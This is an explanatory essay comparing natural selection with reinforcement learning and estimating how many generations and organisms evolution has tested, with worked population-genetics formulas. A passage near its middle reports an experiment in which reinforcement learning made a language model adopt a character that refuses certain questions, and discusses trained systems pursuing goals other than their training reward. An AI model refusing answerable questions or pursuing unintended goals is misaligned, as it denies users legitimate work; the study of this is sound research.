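**Cross's learning rule**, from the psychology of learning, uses no gradients. After an action earns a reward r between 0 and 1, its probability p rises by r(1 − p), and the probability of every other action shrinks by the fraction r. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.6 and the right lever gives 0.3, and a learner chooses left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8. The probability of choosing left rises to 0.68 after a left choice and falls to 0.14 after a right choice, so its average change is 0.2 × 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048. The replicator equation gives the same number, since the average reward is 0.36 and 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.36) = 0.048.

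Börgers and Sarin proved in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (1997) that a learning model of this kind converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit, where steps are very small and very numerous. With large steps, a run of luck can leave the learner permanently choosing the worse lever, much as drift can fix a harmful mutation.

**Bayes' rule** updates the probabilities of hypotheses when new evidence arrives. The new probability is the old one times the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the average likelihood. The replicator equation for separate generations, xᵢfᵢ/f̄, has the same form. In the three-type example, it takes C from 1 per cent to 0.01 × 1.2/1.011 = 1.19 per cent. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) takes this literally and treats each type as a model of its environment, with the types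 that predict it better leaving more offspring. The match holds only for pure selection, because mutation keeps adding new types and Bayes' rule can't add a hypothesis that was missing from the list.

**Multiplicative weights.** Sexual reproduction breaks up genotypes in every generation, so whole genotypes can't serve as the actions. *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) shows that when differences in fitness are small, the standard equations for a sexual population become those of a repeated game between genes. Each gene is a player, and its alleles, the different versions of the gene, are its actions. All the players get the same payoff, the organism's fitness. Each allele's share is multiplied by a factor that depends on its average fitness across the genetic backgrounds in which it occurs. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory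 of Evolution* (2012) calls this average the allele's mixability.

For example, suppose an allele has fitness 1.02 alongside version 1 of another gene and 0.99 alongside version 2, while the competing allele always has fitness 1. If 60 per cent of the population has version 1, the allele averages 1.008 and spreads. If only 30 per cent has version 1, the allele averages 0.999 and declines.

Computer scientists call this update the multiplicative weights algorithm, also called Hedge. Its regret grows slowly with the number of options. Hennes and colleagues quote a bound for a learner with a well-chosen step size and payoffs between 0 and 1. After 10,000 rounds, the learner is at most 372 points behind the best of 1,000 options, or 526 points behind the best of a million.

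In *Diverse forms of selection in evolution and computer science*, a commentary on the 2014 paper, Barton, Novak and Paixão write that the equivalence can explain the effectiveness of either natural selection or the algorithm, depending on one's perspective. The equivalence explains at most half of what selection does. The bound compares the learner with the best option already on the list, and nobody tunes the strength of selection in nature to suit the bound. It also doesn't cover how good alleles get onto the list.

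### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asks which mechanisms can evolve with realistic population sizes and numbers of generations. He treats an organism's mechanism as a function from conditions to responses, such as how much of one protein to make given the levels of the others. Performance is how close the responses come to the ideal ones, averaged over the conditions the organism meets. Each generation can test only a limited number of variants, and the variants that perform better survive.

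Everything that can evolve under this definition can also be learned from examples by an efficient program, but some things that can be learned this way can't evolve. Evolution depends only on the overall score of each variant, while a learning program can use individual examples.

Suppose the right response is to make a protein whenever an odd number of signals from some unknown subset of 60 are present. If all combinations of signals are equally common, any wrong guess at the subset gives the right response exactly half the time. Selection therefore can't favor guesses that are closer to the right subset, and there are about 10¹⁸ subsets to try. A program given individual cases with their correct responses can write each one as an equation and solve for the subset after little more than 60 cases.

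Feldman and Valiant write that evolution's spectacular results tempt people to look for some power in it beyond learning, and that such attempts have not succeeded. In Valiant's model, a mechanism that no program can learn efficiently can't evolve either.

### Where the two differ

The replicator equation matches a very simple kind of reinforcement learning, with one situation, one choice and one reward. Most reinforcement learning research concerns sequences of choices, and evolution lacks several of the tools usually used for these.

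A rat might make 50,000 foraging choices in its life and leave six surviving pups. Selection acts on the six pups, without linking them to particular choices. A learning program can usually link reward to particular choices. In an actor-critic program, one part (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and the other (the actor) adjusts its choices when the results are better or worse than estimated. In a game, the program can therefore learn from a good move before the game ends. Populations have no such estimates to guide the next generation, and a type's fitness is the reproductive success its members actually achieve.

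Westerdale (2024), in *Learning Resembles Evolution*, argues that this difference is smaller than it looks. He studies a learner that moves between a fixed set of states and receives a payoff in each. If we credit a sequence of moves with the payoffs that come before it as well as those that follow, the sequence's frequency grows in proportion to its value, as a gene's frequency does. But his proof assumes that the critic supplies the correct value of every state. It shows that the frequencies follow the same formula once credit has been assigned, whereas a population has no mechanism for assigning it.

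A program can also store its past trials and train on them again, whereas a population keeps only the genotypes of the survivors. It has no record of which mutations failed, so the same lethal mutation keeps arising and killing its carriers. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a lineage that records which action brought a reward and writes this into its successors, and one that changes by selection alone.

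Fitness also differs from a fixed reward because it often depends on the competitors, as in the *E. coli* competitions. Suppose cooperators leave 3 offspring when they meet a cooperator and none when they meet a defector, while defectors leave 5 when they meet a cooperator and 1 when they meet a defector. In a population with 90 per cent cooperators, cooperators average 2.7 offspring and defectors 4.6. The defectors spread, and the population's average falls from 2.89 towards 1. A policy gradient program that controlled the whole mix and tried to raise its average reward would instead increase the share of cooperators, since a population made up entirely of cooperators averages 3. Selection therefore matches the natural policy gradient only if the reward for each action stays fixed while the shares change, although the replicator equation holds even when the rewards change. Separate learning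 programs that play this game against each other can also end up defecting, and according to *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, both selection and reinforcement learning lead to defection unless another mechanism prevents it.

Even without competitors, selection doesn't always favour the highest expected reward, as the example of wet and dry years showed. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a model in which all members of a lineage face the same conditions each generation, and only those that chose the right action reproduce. Suppose early germination succeeds in 70 per cent of years, late germination succeeds in the other 30 per cent, and each successful plant leaves 3 offspring. A lineage that always germinates early averages 2.1 offspring per plant, but the first bad year wipes it out. A lineage that splits 70 to 30 averages only 1.74 offspring per plant, but it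 typically grows by a factor of 1.63 a year and never dies out in the model. The best split always matches the odds of the two kinds of year. If conditions varied independently for each plant, always germinating early would be best, as it would be for a program that maximises expected reward.

Finally, selection can only act on variants that exist. A softmax policy never gives an action a probability of zero, so a rarely chosen action can become common again if its reward improves. In a flask of 1,000 cells, however, a type's share can fall no lower than one cell, and once that cell is lost, the type is gone until the same mutation happens again.

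### Policy or learner?

So far a genotype has stood for an action, but people who compare evolution with AI training usually ask what the genome itself corresponds to in a trained system.

A bacterium's genome is close to a policy, since it largely determines which enzymes the cell makes when it meets a given sugar. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) extends this comparison to evolution in general, treating the genotype as the trainable weights of a neural network and the phenotype as the changing states of its neurons.

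The comparison is much less convincing for animals that learn. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, while a human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, so the genome is too small to encode the strength of each one. It can specify a starting layout, rules for changing the connections, and some of what the brain treats as rewarding. On this view, evolution is an outer loop that selects learners, and the learning in each lifetime is the inner loop. Training a network then corresponds to a childhood, and evolution corresponds to choosing the architecture, the learning rule and the reward function.

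Psychologists have debated a related idea for decades. In 1981, B. F. Skinner claimed that natural selection and reinforcement are two cases of one principle, selection by consequences. Borgstede, in *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, reports the objection that a common principle is unnecessary because learning mechanisms are products of natural selection.

Borgstede then links the two loops mathematically. In his model, the reward value of spending a little more time on an activity equals the expected effect of that time on fitness. If one more hour of foraging adds 0.02 to an animal's expected offspring and one more hour of grooming adds 0.01, foraging should be twice as rewarding. The model describes an animal whose rewards are perfectly adapted to the environment where they evolved. It isn't a measurement of any real animal, and it gives no reason to expect the rewards to still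 track fitness if the environment changes.

Whether evolution counts as reinforcement learning depends on the definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* describes the task of reinforcement learning as using observed rewards to learn an optimal or nearly optimal policy for the environment. Evolution qualifies if reproduction is the reward and a policy is anything that turns a genome and an environment into behaviour. Critics reply that a definition this broad covers almost any kind of optimisation. They add that nobody set a reward for evolution, and that it changes the instructions for building learners rather than changing behaviour directly.

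The defenders have a good answer to the last point, because the textbook definition doesn't require a policy to produce behaviour directly. A program that searches among learning rules and keeps those that earn the most reward is still doing reinforcement learning, with learning rules as its actions. The label still applies, but the outer loop selects something different from what ordinary training adjusts.

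Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object to the comparison on other grounds. They respond to three assumptions that David Abel and colleagues criticised in 2024, including that learning is a search for a solution and that a single reward number can express every goal. In their account, evolution doesn't aim at an objective. An organism only has to meet a minimal criterion, surviving long enough to reproduce, and many different bodies and behaviours can meet it. They connect this with programs that let candidates compete only within the same niche, and so collect many good solutions instead of searching for one, as ordinary optimisation does.

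This is a fair description of how species diversify, since better-adapted bats don't displace beetles, but it describes selection within a niche poorly. All the bacteria in the flask met the minimal criterion, and the type with 10 per cent more offspring still replaced the others. Fitness within a niche is therefore a matter of degree, as reward is in reinforcement learning.

Hamidi and Deacon also suggest that something like Darwinian selection may operate within a single brain, with patterns of neural activity copying themselves and competing. If so, the inner loop would contain selection too, and could produce new reward functions within an individual's lifetime. They acknowledge that these mechanisms are hypothetical.

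### What this means for claims about trained AI systems

Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet many use contraception. This is the basis of a popular argument that training an AI system on a reward may fail to make it want what the reward measures. If the genome is a policy, the case is a direct precedent for training, since selection for one thing produced an agent that pursues others. If the genome specifies a learner, the precedent is weaker. Evolution could only set the brain's rewards in advance and wait a generation for the result, while training changes a network's weights in response to what the network has just done. The case still shows that an optimised system can pursue something other than what it was selected for, but not how often training will have this result.

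Estimates of how much search it takes to produce intelligence also depend on whether the genome is treated as a policy or as the specification of a learner. If the genome is a policy, a lifetime is one training episode, and the number of lifetimes can be compared with the number of episodes in a training run. If the genome specifies a learner, the number of lifetimes measures the search for that learner, and the learning within each lifetime has to be added. Comparing all of evolution with the training of one network then compares an outer loop, which searches for a learner, with an inner loop, in which a learner is trained.

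Other claims don't depend on the label, because researchers can test them on training itself. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob, who faced the same multiple-choice questions marked either A or B. Alice answered questions marked A and refused those marked B, and Bob did the reverse. At first, the model imitated each character about half of the time. After the team applied reinforcement learning using only questions marked A, the model imitated Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions marked A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on those marked B.

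The model kept the ability to answer, since the questions were the same under both labels. Training made an existing behaviour more common, and everything else that Alice did came with it, just as selecting a gene for one effect also spreads its other effects. The team deliberately built in the two characters and doesn't expect natural failures to look much like this one. Experiments on models, rather than the history of life, can settle whether ordinary training also works mainly by selecting among behaviours that a model already has.

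## Counting the generations and the organisms tested

Counting the generations in our line of descent requires different data from counting all the organisms that ever lived, and the two counts are prone to different errors.

### Generations on the human line

We can count the generations between the first cells and living people by splitting the line of descent into periods in which the ancestors reproduced at a roughly steady pace. Dividing the length of each period by its generation time and adding up the results gives the total.

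In *How much life has ever existed on Earth?*, the earth scientist Peter Crockford dates the first cells to at least 3.8 billion years ago. The other dates in the table are round figures, and the animal generation times are rough guesses based on living species. The times for single cells are turnover times, the time a population takes to replace itself. They come from *Prokaryotes* (Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe, 1998), a census of bacteria and archaea, the cells that have no nucleus. The table uses the range for seawater and soil, from 1.5 days for photosynthetic bacteria in the ocean to 900 days for soil bacteria.

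| Period | Length (years) | Generation time | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells, to 700 million years ago | 3.1 billion | 1.5 to 900 days | 1.3 to 750 billion |
| Early animals, to 520 million years ago | 180 million | 0.1 to 1 year | 0.18 to 1.8 billion |
| Vertebrates before mammals, to 200 million years ago | 320 million | 1 to 5 years | 64 to 320 million |
| Mammals before apes, to 25 million years ago | 175 million | 1 to 5 years | 35 to 175 million |
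| Apes and humans | 25 million | 15 to 25 years | 1 to 1.7 million |
| **Total** | 3.8 billion | | **1.5 to 760 billion** |

The single-celled period accounts for 82 per cent of the generations in the low total and 99.7 per cent in the high one. The animal periods account for more only if we combine the slowest cells with the fastest animals. Whitman and colleagues use a turnover time of 16 days for most bacteria in the upper ocean. At that rate, the single-celled period has 71 billion generations, about 30 times the highest figure for all the animal periods together.

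The estimate for this period is also by far the least certain, with a high end 600 times the low end. Nobody knows where our single-celled ancestors lived or how often they divided. For much of this period they also had nuclei, unlike the cells in the census.

Even for living bacteria, the generation time in nature is hard to measure because nobody can watch them divide there. Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, infer it from mutation rates. If a species gains 10⁻⁷ mutations per DNA letter per year in the wild and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per letter per division in the laboratory, it divides about 500 times a year in the wild, or once every 18 hours. The method assumes that the mutation rate per division is the same in both places. *Investigating Evolutionary Rate Variation in Bacteria* reports that the yearly rate varies a thousandfold between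 species. Some of that variation may come from differences in selection or in the mutation rate per division, so it doesn't translate directly into generation times, but it is a reason not to treat one species as representative of all bacteria.

Generation counts are often too high because they use the fastest division rate recorded in the laboratory, which bacteria in the wild rarely have enough food to sustain. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in a rich medium, which would give 8 × 10¹³ generations for the single-celled period, about a hundred times the top of the range in the table.

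### Cells that have ever lived

The number of organisms that have ever lived is the number alive at one time, multiplied by the number of turnovers per year and by the number of years. Each habitat needs its own calculation, because the largest populations can have the slowest turnover.

Whitman and colleagues estimate that 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and archaea are alive today and that 1.7 × 10³⁰ new ones arise each year:

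| Habitat | Cells alive | Turnover time (days) | New cells per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper ocean, photosynthetic | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 | 7.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Upper ocean, other | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 16 | 8.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Deep ocean | 8.2 × 10²⁸ | 300 | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Soil | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 900 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Below the surface of land and seabed | 4.9 × 10³⁰ | 550,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Guts of farm mammals | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 2 × 10²⁷ |

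The upper ocean holds less than 1 per cent of the cells but produces almost 90 per cent of the new ones. Underground cells outnumber those in the guts of farm mammals by a million to one, yet the two groups produce similar numbers of new cells. The underground turnover time of about 1,500 years is a rough estimate based on how much carbon reaches these cells, and Whitman and colleagues themselves doubt it.

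Later work has lowered the estimate of the standing population. According to *Size and Carbon Content of Sub-seafloor Microbial Cells at Landsort Deep*, a larger set of samples reduced the estimated number of cells under the seabed to 2.9 × 10²⁹, about a twelfth of the earlier figure. Flemming and Wuertz, in *Bacteria and archaea on Earth and their abundance in biofilms*, put the worldwide total at 1.2 × 10³⁰. The correction makes almost no difference to the number of trials, because the cells no longer counted hardly ever divide.

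At today's rate, 3.8 billion years would produce 6.5 × 10³⁹ cells. But the rate has changed over time, so in *The geologic history of primary productivity* (2023), Crockford and his colleagues worked from the history of carbon fixation, the process by which plants, algae and some bacteria turn carbon dioxide into the molecules of living things. The oxygen isotopes in sulphate from ancient salt deposits give a clue to how much carbon was being fixed when the deposits formed. The team combined this with other evidence and estimated that life has fixed 10¹¹ to 10¹² gigatonnes of carbon in total. They converted that to 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ cells, using a ratio of carbon to cells calibrated on the modern environment.

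The earlier census figures allow a rough check of this conversion. Life now fixes about 250 gigatonnes of carbon a year while producing 1.7 × 10³⁰ cells, or about 7 × 10²⁷ cells per gigatonne. Multiplying this by the carbon total gives 7 × 10³⁸ to 7 × 10³⁹ cells, close to the published range. The check is only partly independent, since both calculations rely on counts of the cells alive today.

The weak step is applying the modern ratio of new cells to fixed carbon to the whole past. The oceans account for about half of today's carbon fixation but 94 per cent of the new cells in the table. Before plants spread over the land, a tonne of fixed carbon may therefore have corresponded to about twice as many cells as now. This error is small compared with the estimate's range, which already spans a factor of ten. Crockford and his colleagues are most uncertain about the early Proterozoic, when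 oxygen first built up in the atmosphere.

The first cells barely affect the total. The BioNumbers database entry *Productivity of the biosphere before it was powered by the sun* puts production before photosynthesis at between a thousandth and a millionth of today's. Stüeken (2025), in *Exploring productivity hotspots in the Precambrian biosphere*, dates oxygen-releasing photosynthesis to about 3 billion years ago. Leaving out everything before then lowers the count at today's rate only from 6.5 × 10³⁹ to 5.1 × 10³⁹.

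People who write about AI often use an older figure. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have existed. Baum used it to argue that evolution could not have found its results by trying every possible genome, and either end of the range supports that argument. As a count of cells, the upper end matches Crockford's total, but the lower end can't be right, because more than 10³⁰ cells arise in a single year.

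### Why the average cell is misleading

Dividing 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ cells by the roughly 10³⁰ now alive gives 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ turnovers in 3.8 billion years. That is roughly one a year, with a range of one every five months to one every four years. The modern figures of 1.2 × 10³⁰ living cells and 1.7 × 10³⁰ new ones a year fit this rate well, since they imply a turnover about every eight months.

This average mixes ocean bacteria that divide every few days with buried cells that may divide once in a thousand years, so it is not an estimate of the number of generations in our own ancestry. According to the 1998 census, more than nine in ten living cells are underground, but the upper ocean produces almost nine in ten new cells. A line of descent that stayed in the upper ocean for 3.1 billion years would have had 71 billion generations, while one that stayed underground would have had only about 2 million.

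### From cells to new variants

Most of these cells were exact copies of their parents. In 1991, the geneticist John Drake compared viruses, bacteria and fungi whose genes are made of DNA. Their mutation rates per letter differed by a factor of thousands, but species with larger genomes had lower rates, so all of them had about 0.003 mutations per genome per replication. This is now called Drake's rule. Whitman and colleagues use a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per gene, which comes to 0.0016 mutations per genome for a bacterium with 4,000 genes, about half of Drake's value.

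By Drake's rule, about 3 in every 1,000 cells had a new mutation and the other 997 had none, so 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ cells produced 3 × 10³⁶ to 3 × 10³⁷ mutations. The rule doesn't apply to large animals. A human child has about 60 or 70 new mutations, and sexual reproduction also gives nearly every child a new combination of old ones.

Most mutations, too, repeat earlier ones. A bacterium with 5 million DNA letters has 15 million possible single-letter changes, since each letter can change into three others. At 0.003 mutations per division, any particular change turns up about once in 5 billion divisions, and a few millilitres of dense culture hold that many cells. For two particular changes to happen in the same division, the wait is 5 billion times as long, and each further change multiplies it by 5 billion again:

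| Changes in the same division | Divisions needed for a particular combination |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 4 | 6 × 10³⁸ |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁴⁸ |

Even if every cell that ever lived had carried this genome, there would have been enough cell divisions to produce four particular changes at once, but far too few to produce five. Selection does not require simultaneous changes where the intermediate forms survive.

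Whitman and colleagues calculate that four simultaneous mutations in every gene shared by most bacteria of the upper ocean should occur once every 0.4 hours. Their formula gives the wait for one mutation in each of four chosen genes. Four mutations in the same gene would take 24 times as long, about ten hours. Both figures count any mutation in the gene, which is much more likely than mutations at four particular DNA letters. They reasonably conclude that if a widespread gene has hardly changed despite plenty of opportunity to mutate, it is because changes to it do not persist.

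A third reduction applies when the question is about one trait, because most mutations don't affect it. Suppose all 10⁴⁰ cells had carried the same gene of 1,000 letters. At 4 × 10⁻⁷ mutations per division, the gene would have mutated 4 × 10³³ times. But it has only 3,000 possible single-letter changes, so each would have occurred about 10³⁰ times. Real genes change over time, and each accepted change brings new variants within reach. The number of distinct variants tested therefore depends much more on how much the lineages have changed than on how many cells they contained.

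The discounts are easy to apply twice. If an estimate already counts only distinct sequences, multiplying it by 0.003 to exclude unmutated copies removes the same cells again.

### How much of protein sequence space life has explored

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* points out that at most 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ such chains would together have the mass of the Earth. On these figures, life can have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

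Dryden, Thomson and White (2008), in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life*, reach the opposite conclusion, that life may well have tried everything that matters. They estimate how many sequences life has tried:

- **Upper limit:** 10³⁰ bacteria each have 10⁴ genes, every gene is unique, and every gene turns into a completely new one each year for 4 billion years. This gives 4 × 10⁴³ sequences.
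- **Lower limit:** 10⁹ species each have 1,000 sequences of their own, and one sequence per species changes in each generation of one year. They give the result as 4 × 10²¹.

They then lower their estimate of how many sequences there are to search. Many amino acids can replace one another without changing a protein's shape, so perhaps only the class matters, such as whether an amino acid attracts or repels water. With two classes, a chain of 100 has about 10³⁰ sequences, and if only 33 positions on the surface matter, the number falls to about 10¹⁰. Many proteins also consist of units of only about 50 amino acids. In support, they cite experiments in which proteins built from a reduced set of amino acids still fold and work.

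Some of the arithmetic is wrong. The stated assumptions for the lower limit give 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ = 4 × 10¹⁸ sequences. The paper's figure of 4 × 10²¹ would require all 1,000 sequences in a species to change every year. Dryden and colleagues also say that the upper limit covers all chains of 33 amino acids with 20 types, of 50 with 8 types, and of 100 with 3 types. This is true for the chains of 33, but the limit covers only about 3 per cent of the chains of 50 and 0.008 per cent of the chains of 100.

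The upper limit, offered only as an extreme, is also far too high as an estimate. A mutation usually creates at most one new protein sequence, so the 3 × 10³⁷ mutations from Drake's rule are a more realistic ceiling, about a million times lower even before repeats are removed. The lower limit depends on the number of species, which is just as uncertain. Lennon and Locey (2020), in *More support for Earth's massive microbiome*, argue for 10¹² or more kinds of microbe, against a rival estimate of about 10⁶.

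A more basic objection is that evolution doesn't scatter its trials across the space of possible sequences. Isakova, Streltsova and colleagues (2026), in *Descent from a common ancestor restricts exploration of protein sequence space*, measured how widely the versions of thousands of proteins found in living organisms are spread through that space. Their measure, the effective dimension, is the number of positions that would fill the same volume if all 20 amino acids could occur at each. For most protein families across all bacteria and archaea, it is between 10 and 16, although a typical protein has a few hundred positions. A dimension of 16 corresponds to about 10²¹ sequences.

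To find the cause, they simulated protein families with different amounts of selection, different degrees of epistasis and differently shaped family trees. Families that started from one ancestor never came near the theoretical maximum under any of these conditions. Only sequences drawn at random from all the functional ones reached it. Proteins in a family resemble each other largely because they began as the same protein and haven't had time to lose the resemblance. Each position has changed about once on average since the last common ancestor of all living things. In the simulations, the effect of the shared start took about nine changes per position to wear off, which would take over 30 billion years at the past rate.

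Isakova and colleagues also estimate that one large group of bacteria, the Gammaproteobacteria, has explored 10⁻⁶⁴ of the functional space, and all bacteria and archaea about 10⁸ times as much. These fractions are much less certain than the measured spread. To calculate them, the researchers assume that the share of changes a protein can tolerate stays the same however far it moves from known sequences, which they acknowledge is unrealistic and makes the functional space look too large.

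Their study measures the sequences that survived, whereas Dryden and colleagues count every sequence ever tried, including failures. Even with the failures included, the claim of full coverage fails for whole proteins, because nearly all the failures differed only slightly from sequences that worked. The defenders' better argument is that life never needed full coverage. *Does evolution follow a path both straight and wide?*, an article on TalkOrigins, argues that there are few protein shapes and chemical functions compared with the number of sequences, and guesses that the last common ancestor already had the full set. If many sequences can do the same job, a search can succeed after trying very few of the possible sequences.

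### Starting the count later

An estimate of how much search it took to produce intelligence may not need to include bacteria. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers can run computers on electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy. They suggest starting the count with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Baum would start earlier, because he thinks the search also produced a valuable way of organising genomes, which made later improvements easier to find.

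Shulman and Bostrom use a figure of 10¹⁹ living insects. If this number had been alive throughout the past 700 million years, with one to ten generations a year, about 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ animals would have lived. Insects haven't existed for that long, but the figure leaves out other small animals, including soil nematodes, which probably outnumber insects many times over. For apes, the table assumes a constant population of 10 million, which Shulman and Bostrom give as an upper limit for the human population before farming.

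| Start of the count | Generations on the human line | Organisms tested |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 1.5 × 10⁹ to 8 × 10¹¹ | 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ |
| First animals | 3 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10⁹ | 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ |
| First apes | 1 to 1.7 × 10⁶ | about 10¹³ |

Starting the count at the first animals instead of the first cells reduces the number of organisms by a factor of about 10¹¹, but it may reduce the number of generations by a factor of as little as 1.5, if our single-celled ancestors reproduced slowly and our animal ancestors reproduced fast. An estimate that takes its generations from one row and its organisms from another therefore doesn't correspond to any actual search. The number of organisms also doesn't show how much computing each one would take, which depends on its brain size, or how many of them effectively contribute to adaptation.

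Even among animals with brains, only part of selection favoured intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom mention the ongoing contest between parasites and immune systems, and environments so deadly that few animals live long enough to benefit from learning. A count of all animals therefore overstates how much search went into intelligence, but nobody has a good basis for estimating by how much.

Whether to count insects depends on the question. None of them were our ancestors, so their mutations contributed nothing to the human brain, and a count of the trials that fed into the human genome should include only the populations our ancestors belonged to. But insects do count toward the number of trials it took before some lineage reached human-level intelligence, because any of their lineages might have got there first. By the same logic, that count should also include planets where life never produced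 intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom stress that every intelligent species will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, however rare such success is, so the Earth's total could be far below the number of trials usually needed.

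## Working out how much a larger population speeds up the search

The total of 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ cells is already the number of organisms multiplied by the number of generations, so multiplying it by generations again would count them twice. Two searches with the same total are also not necessarily equivalent. A million bacteria over a thousand generations and a thousand bacteria over a million generations both make a billion trials. Suppose one birth in 100,000 brings a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage. Nearly 200 such mutations can then spread through the whole of the small population, one after another, before the search ends, while in the large population the first won't have finished spreading.

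### One mutation, from first copy to last

A useful mutation with s = 0.01 begins as a single copy. Its carrier leaves 1.01 surviving offspring on average, but the actual number depends on luck. In the standard model, offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, so the chance that the carrier leaves none and the mutation is lost in one generation is e^(−1.01), or 36 per cent.

Let P be the chance that the line never dies out. A line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do, which gives 1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P). For small s, P is close to 2s, as quoted earlier. About 98 of every 100 mutations with a 1 per cent advantage disappear, whether the population is large or small.

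The 2 in this formula depends on how much the number of offspring varies by chance. Desai and Fisher (2007), in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, use a model in which it is 1 and give 2.8 for cells that divide in two. According to a formula quoted by Ewert and colleagues, a beneficial mutation's chance of success falls to 2sNₑ/N if the effective population size Nₑ is smaller than the headcount N. The number of successful mutations then depends on Nₑ, not N.

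Once a mutation survives this stage, the ratio of mutants to others grows predictably, by about 1 per cent per generation, so the mutation takes ln(N)/s generations to spread from one copy to half of the population. It takes as long again to spread from half to everyone, which gives the earlier total of 2 ln(N)/s.

| | N = 10⁵ | N = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving early loss | 2% | 2% |
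| Generations to spread, 2 ln(N)/s | 2,300 | 4,140 |
| Generations to spread, 2 ln(Ns)/s | 1,380 | 3,220 |

The last row is more accurate. Lines that survive have usually had a lucky start, and Desai and Fisher show that they later grow as if they had begun with 1/s copies (here 100) instead of one. A given mutation therefore takes about twice as long to spread through a population 10,000 times larger. The larger population's advantage is that it produces 10,000 times as many mutations.

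### When mutations begin to compete

Let U be the rate of beneficial mutations per individual per generation. In Desai and Fisher's model, NU of them arise in each generation and NUs survive early loss. If each survivor spreads before the next appears, the population's average log fitness rises by

v = NUs²

per generation, and doubling the population doubles the speed. This holds as long as NU is much smaller than 1/ln(Ns). With s = 0.02 and U = 10⁻⁵, the two are equal at about 17,000 individuals. In a population of 1,000, a successful mutation arises every 5,000 generations and needs only about 150 to reach a large share, so the search spends nearly all its time waiting for mutations.

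A population of 10 million has the opposite problem. Two successful mutations arise in every generation, and each needs about 610 generations to reach a large share. Some 1,200 others get started in the meantime. If reproduction is asexual, improvements in different lines can't be combined, and most of the lines die out together with whatever useful mutations they carry. This competition is clonal interference. (Desai and Fisher use the term only for a strong mutation beating a weaker one. They treat separately the mutations that fail because they arose in a cell with too few others.)

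Competition of this kind is normal for microbes. *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* (Izutsu, Lake and colleagues, 2024) uses s = 0.012 and U = 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ for laboratory *E. coli*. Even at its smallest daily size, about 5 million cells, such a population has an NU of 8.5, roughly a hundred times the threshold.

### The Desai–Fisher formula

In a large asexual population, almost all beneficial mutations arise in cells of ordinary fitness, whose descendants will die out anyway. Only the mutations in the few fittest cells matter. Suppose these cells are q mutations ahead of the average, so their numbers grow at rate qs.

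After about ln(s/U)/(qs) generations, there are enough of them to produce a successful mutation of their own, which moves the front forward by s. Their descendants need about 2 ln(Ns)/(qs) generations to take over the population, which moves the average forward by qs. In the long run the front and the average must move at the same speed, and this requires

q = 2 ln(Ns)/ln(s/U)

A larger population takes longer to catch up with its fittest cells. Their lead grows, they multiply faster relative to the rest, and the next mutation comes sooner. This is an indirect benefit and a small one. A more careful version of the calculation gives

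v ≈ s² × [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / [ln(s/U)]²

For s = 0.02 and U = 10⁻⁵, ln(s/U) is 7.60, and its square is 57.8.

- With 10⁷ individuals, ln(Ns) is 12.21, so v = 0.0004 × (24.41 − 7.60)/57.8 = 0.000116. The population accepts one change every 172 generations.
- With 10¹⁰ individuals, ln(Ns) is 19.11, so v = 0.0004 × (38.23 − 7.60)/57.8 = 0.000212, or one change every 94 generations.

A population a thousand times larger searches only 1.8 times as fast. The formula for rare mutations, v = NUs², would overstate the speed 340-fold for the smaller population and 190,000-fold for the larger. By the Desai–Fisher formula, even 10³⁰ cells in one well-mixed population would adapt only about seven times as fast as 10⁷ cells. This last estimate is less reliable because the theory assumes that the fittest cells are only slightly fitter than average, which may not hold in so large a population.

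The formula is valid when q is above 2, and here q is 3.2 and 5.0. It agrees reasonably well with Desai and Fisher's separate approximation for mid-sized populations. At 100,000 individuals, where q is exactly 2, the two give 0.000053 and 0.000047. Their theory's predictions were slightly low but agreed well with their simulations. A more exact version of the formula, solved by repeated substitution, gives 0.00016 and 0.00026 for the two populations in the example, a gain of 1.6 times. The speeds are therefore uncertain by tens of per cent, but within the model a thousandfold increase in population still less than doubles the speed.

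An error in s matters more than an error in U. Lowering U tenfold halves the speed of the population of 10⁷, while halving s cuts it to about 30 per cent of its original value.

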